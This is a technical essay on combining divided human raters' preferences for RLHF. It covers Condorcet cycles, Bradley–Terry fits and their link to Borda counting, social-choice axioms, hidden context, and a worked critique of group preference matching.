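# Combining the Preferences of Divided Raters into One Distribution over Responses

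## Rankings, pairwise votes and the Condorcet cycle

Preference aggregation combines many people's judgments about the same options into one collective result. Voting is its oldest form, and most of its concepts come from social choice theory, the field between economics and political science that studies voting rules. Developers of large language models now face the same task when they pay people to compare a model's responses and train the model to produce more of what those people prefer. These raters disagree, sometimes out of carelessness and sometimes because they want different things, but the developer still has to turn their judgments into a single model.

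*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proposes sorting raters into subgroups with consistent preferences, working out how often each subgroup would choose each response, and averaging the results in proportion to subgroup size. The paper calls this group preference matching. The argument for it starts from an old problem with majority votes.

### What raters supply and what a rule returns

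A rater is a person whose comparisons or rankings of responses a developer collects. A ranking lists all the responses to a prompt from best to worst. Three responses allow six rankings, and ten allow more than three million. A profile records each rater's ranking or, where identities don't matter, the share of the population that holds each ranking. The profile determines the pairwise table, which gives, for every two responses, the share of raters who prefer the first to the second. Real raters often compare only some of the pairs, and their choices may contradict one another. Xiao and colleagues generalize the profile to allow for both, but majority preferences can form a cycle even when every rater has a complete and consistent ranking.

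A rule that takes in a profile may return a single winner, a ranking of all the responses, or a response distribution, which gives the probability that a model will produce each possible response. As Xiao and colleagues point out, political scientists have mostly studied winners and economists have mostly studied rankings, whereas a language model produces a distribution. Because a model answers the same prompt many times, it can give one response in 60% of cases and another in 40%. A rule that would be unsuitable for an election with one seat to fill may therefore be sensible for a language model.

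### A cycle made by consistent raters

A Condorcet winner is a response that beats every other response in a pairwise majority vote. It is the natural candidate for a collective choice, but in 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that it need not exist. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, give the standard example. One third of the population ranks three responses a, b, c; another third ranks them b, c, a; the last third ranks them c, a, b. Two thirds therefore prefer a to b, two thirds prefer b to c, and two thirds prefer c to a. These majority preferences form a cycle, even though each rater's own ranking is consistent. Whichever response a developer picks, two thirds of the raters prefer one particular alternative, and every ranking of the three goes against at least one majority.

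Equal thirds might look like a contrivance, so take a lopsided population instead:

- 45% of raters rank a, b, c
- 35% rank b, c, a
- 20% rank c, a, b

In total, 65% of raters prefer a to b (the 45% and 20% groups), 80% prefer b to c (the 45% and 35% groups), and 55% prefer c to a (the 35% and 20% groups).

| Share preferring the row to the column | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 65% | 45% |
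| b | 35% | – | 80% |
| c | 55% | 20% | – |

The cycle is still there. Each majority consists of everyone except one group, so with these three rankings a cycle persists as long as every group makes up less than half of the population.

If no two responses tie, the lack of a Condorcet winner guarantees a cycle, but the responses that a Condorcet winner beats can also form one. Liu and colleagues construct a table of four responses in which one beats each of the others with 51% to 53% of the vote, while those three form a cycle. They also prove that any longer cycle contains a cycle of three responses, so checking triples is enough to tell whether a cycle exists.

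### Scores for responses

Most preference modelling for language models skips the profile and gives each response a number. In the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, response i has a score $r_i$, and the chance that i beats j is

$$P(i \succ j)=\frac{\exp(r_i)}{\exp(r_i)+\exp(r_j)}.$$

The odds that i beats j are $\exp(r_i-r_j)$, so they depend only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores give an even chance, and a lead of 1 gives odds of about 2.7 to 1. The formula can be pictured as a sport in which each player's ability stays the same but the outcome of any one game is uncertain.

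The Plackett–Luce model extends this to whole rankings. A rater picks first place from all the responses, with probabilities proportional to $\exp(r)$, then picks second place from those left over in the same way, and continues until one response remains. The ranking $i_1, i_2, \dots, i_n$ therefore has probability

$$P(i_1 \succ i_2 \succ \dots \succ i_n)=\prod_{k=1}^{n-1}\frac{\exp(r_{i_k})}{\exp(r_{i_k})+\dots+\exp(r_{i_n})}.$$

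Suppose $\exp(r)$ is 3 for a, 2 for b and 1 for c. Under the Plackett–Luce model, the ranking a, b, c has probability 3/6 × 2/3 = 1/3. The probabilities of the three rankings that place a above b add up to 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/10 = 3/5, which is also what the Bradley–Terry formula gives for 3 against 2. The two models always give the same probabilities for pairs.

No set of scores can reproduce a cycle. A majority for a over b requires $r_a > r_b$, a majority for b over c requires $r_b > r_c$, and a majority for c over a requires $r_c > r_a$, so $r_a$ would have to exceed itself. In the 45–35–20 profile, 65% prefer a to b and 80% prefer b to c. Bradley–Terry odds multiply along a chain, so these majorities imply odds of about 7.4 to 1 for a over c, or 88%, while the actual share is 45%.

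No formula can represent a cycle if it gives each response a single score. Liu and colleagues required only that the response a majority prefers get the higher score, and assumed nothing about how a gap in scores translates into a share of votes. They proved that, barring ties, such scores exist if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) similarly argues that several newer preference models, including Plackett–Luce when used to compare more than two responses at once, cannot express a cycle because their decisions still rest on scalar scores.

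A profile is Bradley–Terry-embeddable when one set of scores reproduces its pairwise table exactly. Many profiles without a cycle are not embeddable, even though their majorities put the responses in order. For example, if 60% of raters prefer a to b, 60% prefer b to c and 60% prefer a to c, the majority order is a, b, c. But Bradley–Terry would require 69% to prefer a to c, because the odds of 1.5 to 1 for a over b and for b over c multiply to 2.25 to 1.

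### How comparisons train a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the standard method for training a language model on such judgments. The developer has the model write pairs of responses to many prompts, and raters mark the one they prefer in each pair, usually with a single rater per comparison. The developer then fits a reward model, a network that gives each response y to a prompt x a score $r(x,y)$, by making the recorded choices as likely as possible under Bradley–Terry. The fit minimizes the average of $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the response the rater chose, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\sigma(u)=1/(1+\exp(-u))$. Finally, the developer trains the language model towards a high average reward, minus a penalty for moving far from the distribution it started with. According to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*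 (2024), the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues that launched the method justified the Bradley–Terry formula as a special case of an older psychological rule about how people choose between options. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* still describes Bradley–Terry as the predominant choice. The fit returns scores even when the preferences contain a cycle. When raters compare all pairs equally often, ordering responses by those scores gives the same ranking as Borda counting, an old points-based election rule.

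### Cycles in theory

The theoretical probability of a cycle depends on how we assume the rankings arise. Under the simplest assumption, impartial culture, each rater is equally likely to have any of the possible rankings. With three raters and three responses, 12 of the 216 equally likely profiles are cyclic (5.6%). Adding raters raises this probability only to about 8.8%. Liu and colleagues instead drew the population shares of the six rankings of three responses at random, and about 6% of the draws produced a cycle.

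Adding responses has a much bigger effect. With 25 raters under impartial culture, simulations put the chance that no Condorcet winner exists at 8.4% for three options and 47.5% for ten. Liu and colleagues worked out what happens in the limit. In their setting each of m raters, with m at least three, independently draws a ranking from the same Plackett–Luce model. The weights $\exp(r)$ all lie between two positive constants, and m stays fixed while the number of responses n grows. The probability that a Condorcet winner exists then falls, up to logarithmic factors, like

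$$n^{\,1-m/\lceil m/2\rceil},$$

where $\lceil m/2\rceil$ is m/2 rounded up. For three raters this is $n^{-1/2}$, so a hundredfold increase in responses cuts the chance roughly tenfold. For five raters the exponent is −2/3, and for any even number it is −1. The probability of at least one cycle among the responses approaches one much faster, with a shortfall that shrinks exponentially in n. Earlier work by May in 1971 and Sauermann in 2022 had covered impartial culture. The surprise in the newer result is that unequal weights leave the rate unchanged, so that even a response with a clear head start eventually stops being a Condorcet winner.

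How far this result applies to real prompts depends on the assumption that the weights are bounded. Under that assumption, the chance that a given rater ranks any particular response first falls to zero as n grows, because the combined weight of its rivals keeps increasing. This is plausible for thousands of roughly comparable answers, but not for a list that grows mainly by adding hopeless ones, whose weights would fall below any fixed floor. The proven upper bound is also very loose, and still exceeds 1 for three raters and a million responses. The support for the rate at realistic sizes comes from Liu and colleagues' simulations, which follow it closely.

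The cycles in this theorem come from the noise of sampling only a handful of raters, not from division among them. All the raters draw from one set of scores, and in a very large population of such raters the pairwise table would match Bradley–Terry exactly and contain no cycle. In the 45–35–20 profile, however, the cycle holds for the whole population, so recruiting more raters would only confirm it.

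### Cycles in real votes and ratings

Cycles almost never occur in national elections, which have few options and many voters. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet’s paradox*, reconstructed voters' rankings in 253 elections across 59 countries from surveys in which respondents rated parties or candidates on an 11-point scale. They found no cycles in the 212 parliamentary elections and only one in the 41 presidential elections, in Peru in 2011. That cycle disappeared when they weighted the respondents to correct for under-represented groups.

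Condorcet winners are also common in actual elections. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, found one in 536 of 538 American elections with ranked ballots, 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish council elections and all 328 of their Australian elections. The two American exceptions were cycles with some very thin margins. In a 2021 Minneapolis council race with roughly 10,000 voters, the three majorities had leads of 15, 73 and 225 votes. In a 2022 Oakland school board race, the leads were 46, 299 and 557 votes.

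Part of the explanation is probably that voters tend to place political candidates along a common line, such as left to right. If all voters do so and prefer candidates nearer to their own position, majorities cannot cycle. Answers to an open-ended question need not fall along any such line.

Cycles are more common in smaller electorates. Todd and Volić found a Condorcet winner in 73.62% of 22,309 polls on a free online voting service. The polls with a winner averaged 33 ballots and nine options, and some of the others may have ended in ties instead of cycles. Andrew Myers, who runs the service, counted cycles in 17% of an earlier set of polls with at least 10 votes, but in only 2.1% of those with at least 100. The frequency of cycles also depends on what is being ranked. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) reports a strict Condorcet winner in 86% of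 its elections overall, but in 37% of those that rank cities. Another 28% of the city rankings had an option that tied with at least one other but lost to none. In the remaining 35%, every option lost to some other option, so there must have been a cycle.

Only a few people judge each AI output, so these ratings are more like small polls than national elections. In *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), panels of five professional designers ranked images from four generators, with 80 prompts for each of nine criteria. The panels' majority preferences formed cycles on 6% to 15% of prompts, depending on the criterion, compared with 21% for random rankings. The researchers also drew five raters and four items at a time from existing datasets and found cycles in 10.7% of cases for sushi, 14.6% for films and 6.0% for AI-generated images in a photographic style.

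The sushi figure seems largely due to the size of the panels. *Carrot and Stick* (2024) counted all the raters together in a selected subset of sushi rankings and found no cycle among any three items. In every Bradley–Terry table with unequal scores, the majority for the top item of a triple over the bottom one is larger than the majority for the top over the middle or the middle over the bottom. Only 69% of the sushi triples met this condition, though sampling error may account for some of the failures. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) also found very few cyclic triples in most of its election and joke-rating data.

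Zhu and colleagues infer too much from their low cycle rates when they take them as evidence that the designers do not split into factions. They reason that factions would push cycles above the random level, but a divided population can produce no cycles at all. Suppose half of a population ranks four images in one order and the other half ranks them in the reverse order. Any panel of five then has a majority from one half, and its pairwise majorities follow that half's ranking, so it never produces a cycle.

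*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a pipeline for cleaning the comparisons used to train reward models, lists three common sources of cycles in training data: near ties between similar answers, subjective tasks with several defensible answers, and conflicting groups of annotators. The pipeline corrects or down-weights comparisons that create cycles and contradict a trusted reward model. This is probably harmless for near ties, but when groups of raters want different things, it removes the evidence of their disagreement. With only one rater per comparison, one can seldom tell from the data whether a cycle came from a near tie or from conflicting groups.

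## What a single score does to divided raters

When no set of scores can reproduce the pairwise table, a Bradley–Terry fit can only approximate it.

### How the fit adds up votes

Let $m_{ij}$ be the number of recorded comparisons in which response i beat response j, and let $n_{ij}=m_{ij}+m_{ji}$ be the number of times raters compared the two. The fit minimizes

$$L(r)=-\sum_{i\neq j}m_{ij}\log\sigma(r_i-r_j),$$

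where the sum takes each pair in both orders.

The derivative of $\log\sigma(u)$ is $1-\sigma(u)$, so the derivative of the loss with respect to one score $r_k$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_k}=-\sum_{j\neq k}\left[m_{kj}-n_{kj}\,\sigma(r_k-r_j)\right].$$

At the minimum this is zero for every response, which gives

$$\sum_{j\neq k}m_{kj}=\sum_{j\neq k}n_{kj}\,\sigma(r_k-r_j).$$

The left side is the number of comparisons that k won, and the right side is the number of wins predicted from the scores. The fit can therefore be wrong about every pair, as long as the errors for each response cancel out.

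Now suppose that raters compare every pair equally often. Dividing by the common count gives

$$B_k=\sum_{j\neq k}P(k\succ j)=\sum_{j\neq k}\sigma(r_k-r_j).$$

The Borda score $B_k$ is the number of responses a rater ranks below k, averaged over raters. If $r_i>r_j$, then i has a higher predicted chance than j of beating any third response, and a better than even chance of beating j, so $B_i>B_j$. Likewise, if $r_i=r_j$, then $B_i=B_j$. The fitted scores therefore rank the responses in the same order as their Borda scores. Xiao and colleagues give a version of this derivation and credit the result to Siththaranjan and colleagues (2024).

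In the 45–35–20 profile, 65% of raters prefer a to b and 45% prefer a to c, so a's Borda score is 1.10. The Borda scores of b and c are 1.15 and 0.75, so b comes first. Solving the equations with c's score r set to 0 gives 0.477 for a and 0.545 for b. Softmax, which divides each $\exp(r)$ by the sum of all three, turns these scores into a response distribution of 37.2% for a, 39.8% for b and 23.1% for c.

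| Pair | Actual share | Share the scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 65% | 48.3% |
| b over c | 80% | 63.3% |
| c over a | 55% | 38.3% |

Each prediction falls short by 16.7 points. The errors are equal because any share a loses against b in the predictions must be matched by an equal gain against c, and likewise for the other two responses. The resulting order, b, a, c, contradicts two of the three majorities, whereas a, b, c would have contradicted only the smallest.

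### When some pairs come up more often

With uneven sampling, the fit still matches each response's predicted wins to its actual wins, but those totals now depend on which opponents the response was compared with. In the extreme case, one pair is left out. The other two pairs then form a chain, and scores can reproduce the win rates in both exactly. For the 45–35–20 profile, this gives the following distributions.

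| Pair left out | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 40% | 23% |
| a and c | 60% | 32% | 8% |
| a and b | 14% | 69% | 17% |
| b and c | 36% | 20% | 44% |

The raters' opinions are the same in every row, yet each of the three responses comes first in at least one row. Milder imbalances shift the scores in the same directions, but by less. In RLHF the pairs usually come from the model's own samples, so the responses it already produces often also appear most often in the comparisons. A developer who wants the scores to reflect only the raters' opinions has to control which pairs the raters see, or reweight the pairs afterwards.

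### Majorities that the fit overrules

Social choice theorists test aggregation rules against axioms, which are conditions that a reasonable rule should meet. One axiom, pairwise majority consistency, requires that if the majority preferences put all the responses in a single order, the rule returns that order. *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, 2020) shows that Bradley–Terry fails it. In the paper's example, a beats b by 3 votes to 2, a beats c by 3 votes to 2, and b beats c by 10 votes to 1. The majority order is a, b, c, but the fitted scores are 0 for a, 0.316 for b and −1.256 for c. Bradley–Terry scores b above a because b beats c by a much wider margin than a does.

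This failure does not depend on the uneven number of comparisons, here 5, 5 and 11, although both Xiao and colleagues and Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, say it does. With equal counts and the same percentages, the Borda scores are 1.20 for a and 1.31 for b, so b still wins. Noothigattu and colleagues also drew random tables of three responses in which every majority agreed with the order a, b, c, and found that Bradley–Terry ranked the responses in a different order in 16.6% of them.

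The Borda equivalence explains this figure. With each majority's lead measured in percentage points, b overtakes a when b's lead over c is larger than a's lead over c plus twice a's lead over b. This happens in one twelfth of the tables. In another twelfth, a's lead over b is so large that c overtakes b, and together the two cases make one sixth. Real tables are not uniform draws, so one sixth does not predict how often a reward model's ranking will contradict a majority, but it does show that the failure doesn't require unusual data.

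Majority consistency is a weaker condition, which requires only that a response ranked first by more than half of the raters come first. The fit fails this too. Suppose 55% of raters rank a, b, c and 45% rank b, c, a. The Borda scores are 1.10 for a and 1.45 for b, and the softmax of the fitted scores is about 33% for a, 55% for b and 12% for c. If the developer needed one response for everybody, b would be a sensible choice, since no rater puts it last and 45% put a last. Noothigattu and colleagues make a similar point when they describe the failure on pairs as a trade-off, in which the fit keeps a strong preference and gives up a weak one. The result is harder to defend as a distribution, because the response that most raters like best appears only about a third of the time, and this is because its supporters also prefer b to c.

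### Even unanimous preferences can lose

Pareto optimality requires a rule to rank one response above another whenever every rater prefers it. Bradley–Terry satisfies this when each response is free to take any score. Suppose that i beats j head to head and also does better than j against every other response, as it must if all the raters prefer it and they compare all pairs equally often. Noothigattu and colleagues observe that if the fit gave i the lower score, swapping the two scores would make the recorded choices more likely, so the original scores were not the best fit.

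Real reward models compute scores from features of the text, typically with a weighted sum as the last step, so they can't set each response's score independently. Ge and colleagues studied rewards of this linear form, with the features held fixed, and found that both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency can fail even with equal counts for all pairs. Their example uses two features. Response a is at (2, 1), b is at (1, 1) and c is at (0, 0), and each has a near-copy. One part of the population ranks a above b above c, and the rest rank them in reverse, but everyone prefers the copy of c to c. The copy's first feature is slightly lower than c's, and its second is higher by an even smaller amount.

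Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that, with suitable group sizes, the disputes over a, b and c push nearly all the weight onto the first feature. The fit then scores c above its copy, even though every rater prefers the copy. The two are so close together that misordering them adds almost nothing to the loss. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that pairwise majority consistency also fails in this example, because some linear reward would have produced the majority's full ranking.

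Making the reward function more flexible does not necessarily fix this. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that both axioms can still fail for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, and that Pareto optimality can still fail for small neural networks with bounded weights. They recover Pareto optimality for linear rewards by changing the data, in an idealized setting where the differences between compared responses have equal length and point evenly in all directions. Instead of minimizing a loss, *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) sets up a linear programme, and any reward that solves it satisfies Pareto optimality and all the majority axioms discussed here. Ge and colleagues also design a rule that satisfies these axioms without minimizing a loss.

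These results all show that a failure is possible, and their constructions put responses exactly where they do the most damage. Large reward models also learn their features, which gives them more flexibility than a fixed set of features would. I would therefore treat the Pareto failures as a warning about small differences between similar responses, and the Borda result as the better guide to what happens when groups of raters disagree.

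### Hidden context

Raters often disagree for reasons that the developer never records. For example, one may judge an answer as a beginner and another as an expert. Information that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input is called hidden context. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) report in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that fitting one reward across hidden contexts can give very different results from expected utility, which ranks responses by their average benefit.

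Suppose people ask whether a certain painkiller is safe, and the model can say "yes" or "yes, unless you are pregnant". For 90% of them, the short answer is better by 1 unit of benefit because it saves them time. For the 10% who are pregnant, the warning is better by 20 units. If each rater picks the answer that serves them best, the short answer wins 90% of the comparisons and gets the higher score. But the warning does more good on average, because its gain is 2 units per person when averaged over everyone, compared with 0.9 for the short answer.

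Noise in the votes helps only a little. People with a weak preference might choose less consistently. Under Bradley–Terry, a 1-unit advantage would lead the 90% to choose the short answer only 73% of the time, but that answer would still win about 66% of all comparisons. A vote records which response someone prefers but not by how much, so a large benefit to a few people counts no more than a small benefit to the same number. Benefits to different people may not share a common unit, in which case expected utility isn't a clear standard either. Even so, a developer would be wrong to read the fitted score as a measure of average quality.

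Group membership in the 45–35–20 profile is also hidden context. The reward model receives majorities of 65%, 80% and 55%, without information about which raters belong to more than one of them.

### When one distribution matches every pair

So far the question has been which response comes first. For a model that samples its responses, the probabilities matter as well. Xiao and colleagues start from the case of two responses, where 60% of raters prefer the first. Always giving the first would ignore the other 40%, so they propose to give the responses 60% and 40% of the time. A preference matching distribution extends this to any number of responses: for every pair, the odds between their probabilities equal the odds in the pairwise table,

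$$\frac{p_i}{p_i+p_j}=P(i\succ j).$$

Xiao and colleagues prove that such a distribution, with every probability above zero, exists exactly when the profile is Bradley–Terry-embeddable. If the distribution exists, setting $r_i=\log p_i$ turns the equation above into the Bradley–Terry formula, so one set of scores reproduces the whole table. Conversely, if a set of scores reproduces the table, setting $p_i=\exp(r_i)/\sum_k\exp(r_k)$ gives a distribution that matches it, because the common denominator cancels in every pair.

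If no pair is unanimous, we can also test directly whether one set of scores fits by multiplying the odds of i over j, j over k, and k over i for any three responses. If one set of scores fits, the product is 1, because each score is added once and subtracted once in the exponent. Conversely, let $r_i$ be the log-odds of i over a fixed response z. If every product that involves z is 1, the log-odds of i over j must be $r_i-r_j$, which is the Bradley–Terry model. In the 45–35–20 profile, the product is (65/35) × (80/20) × (55/45), or about 9.1, so no preference matching distribution exists.

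Dong and colleagues use the logarithm of this product to measure how much loss a reward model can never remove. They split the loss above the theoretical minimum into two parts. One comes from treating different responses as the same, and the other from pairwise votes that no single score can fit. More detailed features reduce the first part but can increase the second by revealing cycles that coarser features hid. In their experiments, the total loss was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. Adding features can't worsen the best possible fit, because a score can always be built that ignores the extra ones. The rise in loss with more detail must therefore come from limited data, imperfect training or restrictions on the scores. Using a larger reward model never removes the cyclic part of the votes.

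Xiao and colleagues turn the matching condition into an axiom called preference matching, which requires the rule to return a preference matching distribution whenever one exists. The standard fit satisfies this axiom if we take the softmax of its scores as the response distribution. Whether the trained model samples from that softmax depends on the later policy training. When a preference matching distribution exists, uneven sampling doesn't affect the result, because scores that predict every pair's win rate correctly balance predicted and observed wins however often each pair comes up.

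A second axiom, preference equivalence, also applies to profiles that aren't embeddable. It requires $p_i=p_j$ whenever one can rename the responses so that i takes the name of j and the profile as a whole stays the same. In Condorcet's example of equal thirds, one can rename a as b, b as c, and c as a. Each group's ranking becomes that of another group of the same size, so the profile is unchanged and each response must have probability one third.

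The official wording of the axiom is too loose. It requires only that some renaming restore the original profile after i and j are swapped. Swapping them again always does this, so the axiom would require a uniform distribution for every profile. The proof uses the stricter condition, and the standard fit satisfies that version of the axiom. A renaming that maps i to j and leaves the profile unchanged also leaves the pairwise table unchanged, so the rows of i and j contain the same numbers in some order. Their Borda scores are therefore equal, and so are their fitted scores.

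Neither axiom applies to the 45–35–20 profile, which is neither embeddable nor symmetric. The fit can therefore satisfy both and still return 37%, 40% and 23%, which match no group's size and no pair's odds. Group preference matching is meant to fill this gap.

### The case for standard practice

Xiao and colleagues argue that the failures on majorities matter less than they seem, because the usual practice of using one rater per comparison rarely produces data that causes them. Suppose exactly one rater judges each pair of responses to a prompt. Every entry in the pairwise table is then 0 or 1, and a response's Borda score is the number of other responses it beat. Ranking responses by this number is a voting method called the Copeland rule. A Condorcet winner beats every other response, so it has the most victories and comes first. When there are no cycles, the number of victories falls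 with each step down the majority order, so the fit returns that order.

If several raters judge each pair, the developer can get the same result by recording only the majority's verdict. The loss becomes

$$-\sum_{i\neq j}\mathbf{1}\left[P(i\succ j)>\tfrac12\right]\log\sigma(r_i-r_j),$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the majority prefers i and 0 otherwise. Xiao and colleagues prove that, when all raters have complete rankings, this version satisfies Pareto optimality and all the majority axioms. The proof needs a free score for each response. With linear rewards, Ge and colleagues show that majority labels restore pairwise majority consistency, but that no rule which looks only at majorities can guarantee Pareto optimality.

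The argument for majority labels is sound as far as rankings go. The argument for one rater per pair is much weaker, because one rater's choice is weak evidence of what most of the population prefers. If we draw one random rater from the 45–35–20 profile for each of the three pairs, the chance that a wins both of its comparisons is 0.65 × 0.45, or about 29%. The chance is 28% for b and 11% for c. So in 68% of such datasets, the fit would correctly identify a Condorcet winner in the data, although the population has none. A different set of raters could easily produce another winner.

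The argument also assumes that different raters may judge different pairs of responses from the same set. Xiao and colleagues quote a 2022 OpenAI paper in which one rater ranks four to nine responses to a prompt. If that ranking is strict, no cycle can occur, and the fit for that prompt returns that rater's order. A reward model also shares its parameters across prompts. Where it treats many prompts as similar, it effectively pools the votes of the raters who judged them, and the result should move back towards Borda.

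The defence helps a developer even less if they want a distribution. A Condorcet winner in a table of zeros and ones never loses, and Noothigattu and colleagues point out that the likelihood then has no finite maximum, because raising the winner's score always improves the fit. As its score grows, its softmax probability approaches 100%. With two responses and a 60–40 split, majority labels therefore lead to 100% and 0%, which Xiao and colleagues call unfair when they introduce preference matching. The modified loss fails their own first axiom on the simplest possible profile, which the ordinary loss handles correctly. In practice, a developer would stop training early or penalize large scores, which would keep the probabilities away from the extremes. But the probabilities would then depend on these training choices and not on how many raters preferred each response.

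If the majorities form a cycle of three, the fit has a finite solution, but it is no more informative. Each response wins one majority comparison, so all three scores are equal and each response gets one third of the probability. This happens for the 45–35–20 profile and for every other cycle of three responses. Suppose 49% of raters rank a, b, c, another 49% rank b, c, a, and 2% rank c, a, b. The majorities still form a cycle, so c also gets one third, although 98% of raters prefer b to it.

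## Averaging subgroup distributions by size

When no single distribution can match the preferences of all the raters, several distributions may still match the preferences of smaller groups. Group preference matching, as Xiao and colleagues define it, has three steps:

1. Divide the raters into subgroups so that each rater belongs to exactly one, and every subgroup's profile is Bradley–Terry-embeddable.
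2. Find each subgroup's preference matching distribution from its own pairwise table.
3. Average these distributions, weighting each by its subgroup's share of the raters.

If there are m raters, and subgroup k has $m_k$ members and the distribution $p^{(k)}$, the combined probability of response i is

$$p^*_i=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{m_k}{m}\,p^{(k)}_i.$$

Suppose 60% of raters form a subgroup whose pairwise odds correspond to weights of 3 for response a, 2 for b and 1 for c, which give probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The other 40% have weights of 1, 1 and 4, which give 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. The combined probability of a is 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1/6, or 36.7%, and the same calculation gives 26.7% for b and 36.7% for c. For a model, following this distribution is equivalent to picking a rater at random before each answer and then sampling from the distribution of that rater's subgroup.

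Weighting subgroups by size extends the simple case of two responses, where a 60–40 split among raters leads to a 60–40 split among answers. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) had already used preference matching, but for the later stage in which the developer trains the language model on the rewards.

The definition doesn't specify which partition a developer should use. Xiao and colleagues address this with two theorems about profiles of complete rankings, which state that a suitable partition always exists and that every suitable partition gives the same combined distribution. Their third axiom, group preference matching, requires a rule to return this distribution for every complete profile.

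### Existence, with every rater alone

The existence proof puts each rater in a subgroup of one. It then has to show that a single ranking is embeddable, and strictly speaking it isn't. A rater who ranks a, b, c always prefers a to b, whereas the Bradley–Terry model gives a probability below 1 for any finite scores. The proof therefore replaces certainty with near-certainty. Each response beats the next one down with probability $1-\epsilon$, so each response's probability is $c=\epsilon/(1-\epsilon)$ times that of the response above it. Making the probabilities add up to 1 gives

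$$p_i=\frac{(1-c)\,c^{\,i-1}}{1-c^{\,n}}$$

for the response in place i out of n. With three responses and $\epsilon$ at 1%, the distribution is about 98.99%, 1.00% and 0.01%. As $\epsilon$ shrinks to zero, the top response's probability approaches 100%.

This extension of the definition is harmless. We can reach the same result without a limit by writing the matching condition as

$$p_i\,P(j\succ i)=p_j\,P(i\succ j),$$

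which allows probabilities of zero. For a rater who ranks a, b, c, the only distribution that satisfies it gives 100% to a.

The theorem does need each rater's preferences to be consistent, because a rater whose own choices form a cycle can't be a subgroup alone.

In the 45–35–20 profile, putting raters alone, or grouping those with identical rankings, gives

$$0.45\,(1,0,0)+0.35\,(0,1,0)+0.20\,(0,0,1)=(0.45,\,0.35,\,0.20).$$

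The standard fit gave 37%, 40% and 23%, so it put b ahead of a, while group preference matching puts a ahead of b. The paper shows more generally that the standard fit doesn't always return the group preference matching distribution.

For this profile the uniqueness claim is also correct, because no embeddable subgroup can contain raters with different rankings. Suppose a subgroup has x raters with the ranking a, b, c, y with b, c, a, and z with c, a, b. If all three numbers are above zero, the product of the odds around the cycle is

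$$\frac{x+z}{y}\times\frac{x+y}{z}\times\frac{y+z}{x}.$$

A profile is embeddable only if its product is 1, but here the product is always at least 8. If the subgroup contains only two of the rankings, its members split on two pairs and agree on the third. The odds on the split pairs cancel, so Bradley–Terry would require a tie on the pair where everyone agrees. Every admissible partition therefore separates the three rankings, and the average is always 45%, 35% and 20%.

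### The partition in the Condorcet example

Xiao and colleagues introduce their rule with Condorcet's equal thirds, represented by three raters. They put the rater who ranks a, b, c in one subgroup and the other two in a second, and describe both subgroups as free of cyclic preferences. Their definition sets a stricter requirement, which the two-rater subgroup doesn't meet.

One rater in the pair ranks the responses b, c, a, and the other ranks them c, a, b. They tie on b against c and on a against b, but both prefer c to a. Their majorities contain no strict cycle, but the ties would require all three responses to have equal scores, and c would then beat a only half the time. The pair therefore has no preference matching distribution, even in the limit that the existence proof uses, so the formula doesn't apply to it.

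The paper nevertheless calculates the probability of a as 1/3 × 100% + 2/3 × 0% = 1/3. It uses 0% for the pair because, it says, neither rater prefers a. But one of them does prefer a to b. Neither ranks a first, so the paper has used the share of first places instead of the pair's matching distribution, without saying so. The answer is still right, because treating each of the three raters as a separate subgroup also gives one third to each response, and that partition is admissible.

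### Two raters and two answers

The uniqueness theorem fails for a population of two raters. Suppose one ranks a, b, c and the other ranks c, b, a. They disagree about every pair, so every pair is tied in the pairwise table.

| Partition | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both raters together | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Each rater alone | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

Together, the two raters tie on every pair, as equal scores predict, so they form an embeddable subgroup with a uniform distribution. The definition also allows each rater to be a separate subgroup, in which case one contributes 100% for a and the other 100% for c.

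Suppose a is a brief answer, c is a long one, and b is of medium length. Everyone's second choice is then b. The model gives the medium answer a third of the time if the developer keeps the raters together, but never if the developer separates them. The weight given to a compromise therefore depends on the partition, and the theorem was supposed to rule out this kind of influence.

The proof, in the appendix of the June 2025 preprint, starts from the claim that an embeddable subgroup's distribution is the average of its members' distributions. If that were true, averaging the subgroups by size would be the same as averaging all the raters, and the partition would cancel out. The algebra after this step is correct, but the paper doesn't justify the step, and the two raters are a counterexample. The claim holds when there are only two responses, since the share of raters who prefer a response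 is then also the share who rank it first. With three or more, the matching distribution also depends on how raters order the responses below their favourite.

One could object that a single ranking is embeddable only in the limit, and allow only subgroups that meet the original definition exactly. But then Condorcet's equal thirds would have no admissible partition at all, so the existence theorem would fail. Uniqueness would fail too. Take twelve raters, three for each of these rankings:

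- a, b, c
- a, c, b
- b, c, a
- c, b, a

Half of the twelve raters rank a first and half rank it last, and they are evenly split between b and c. Every pair ties, so the raters together give each response a probability of one third.

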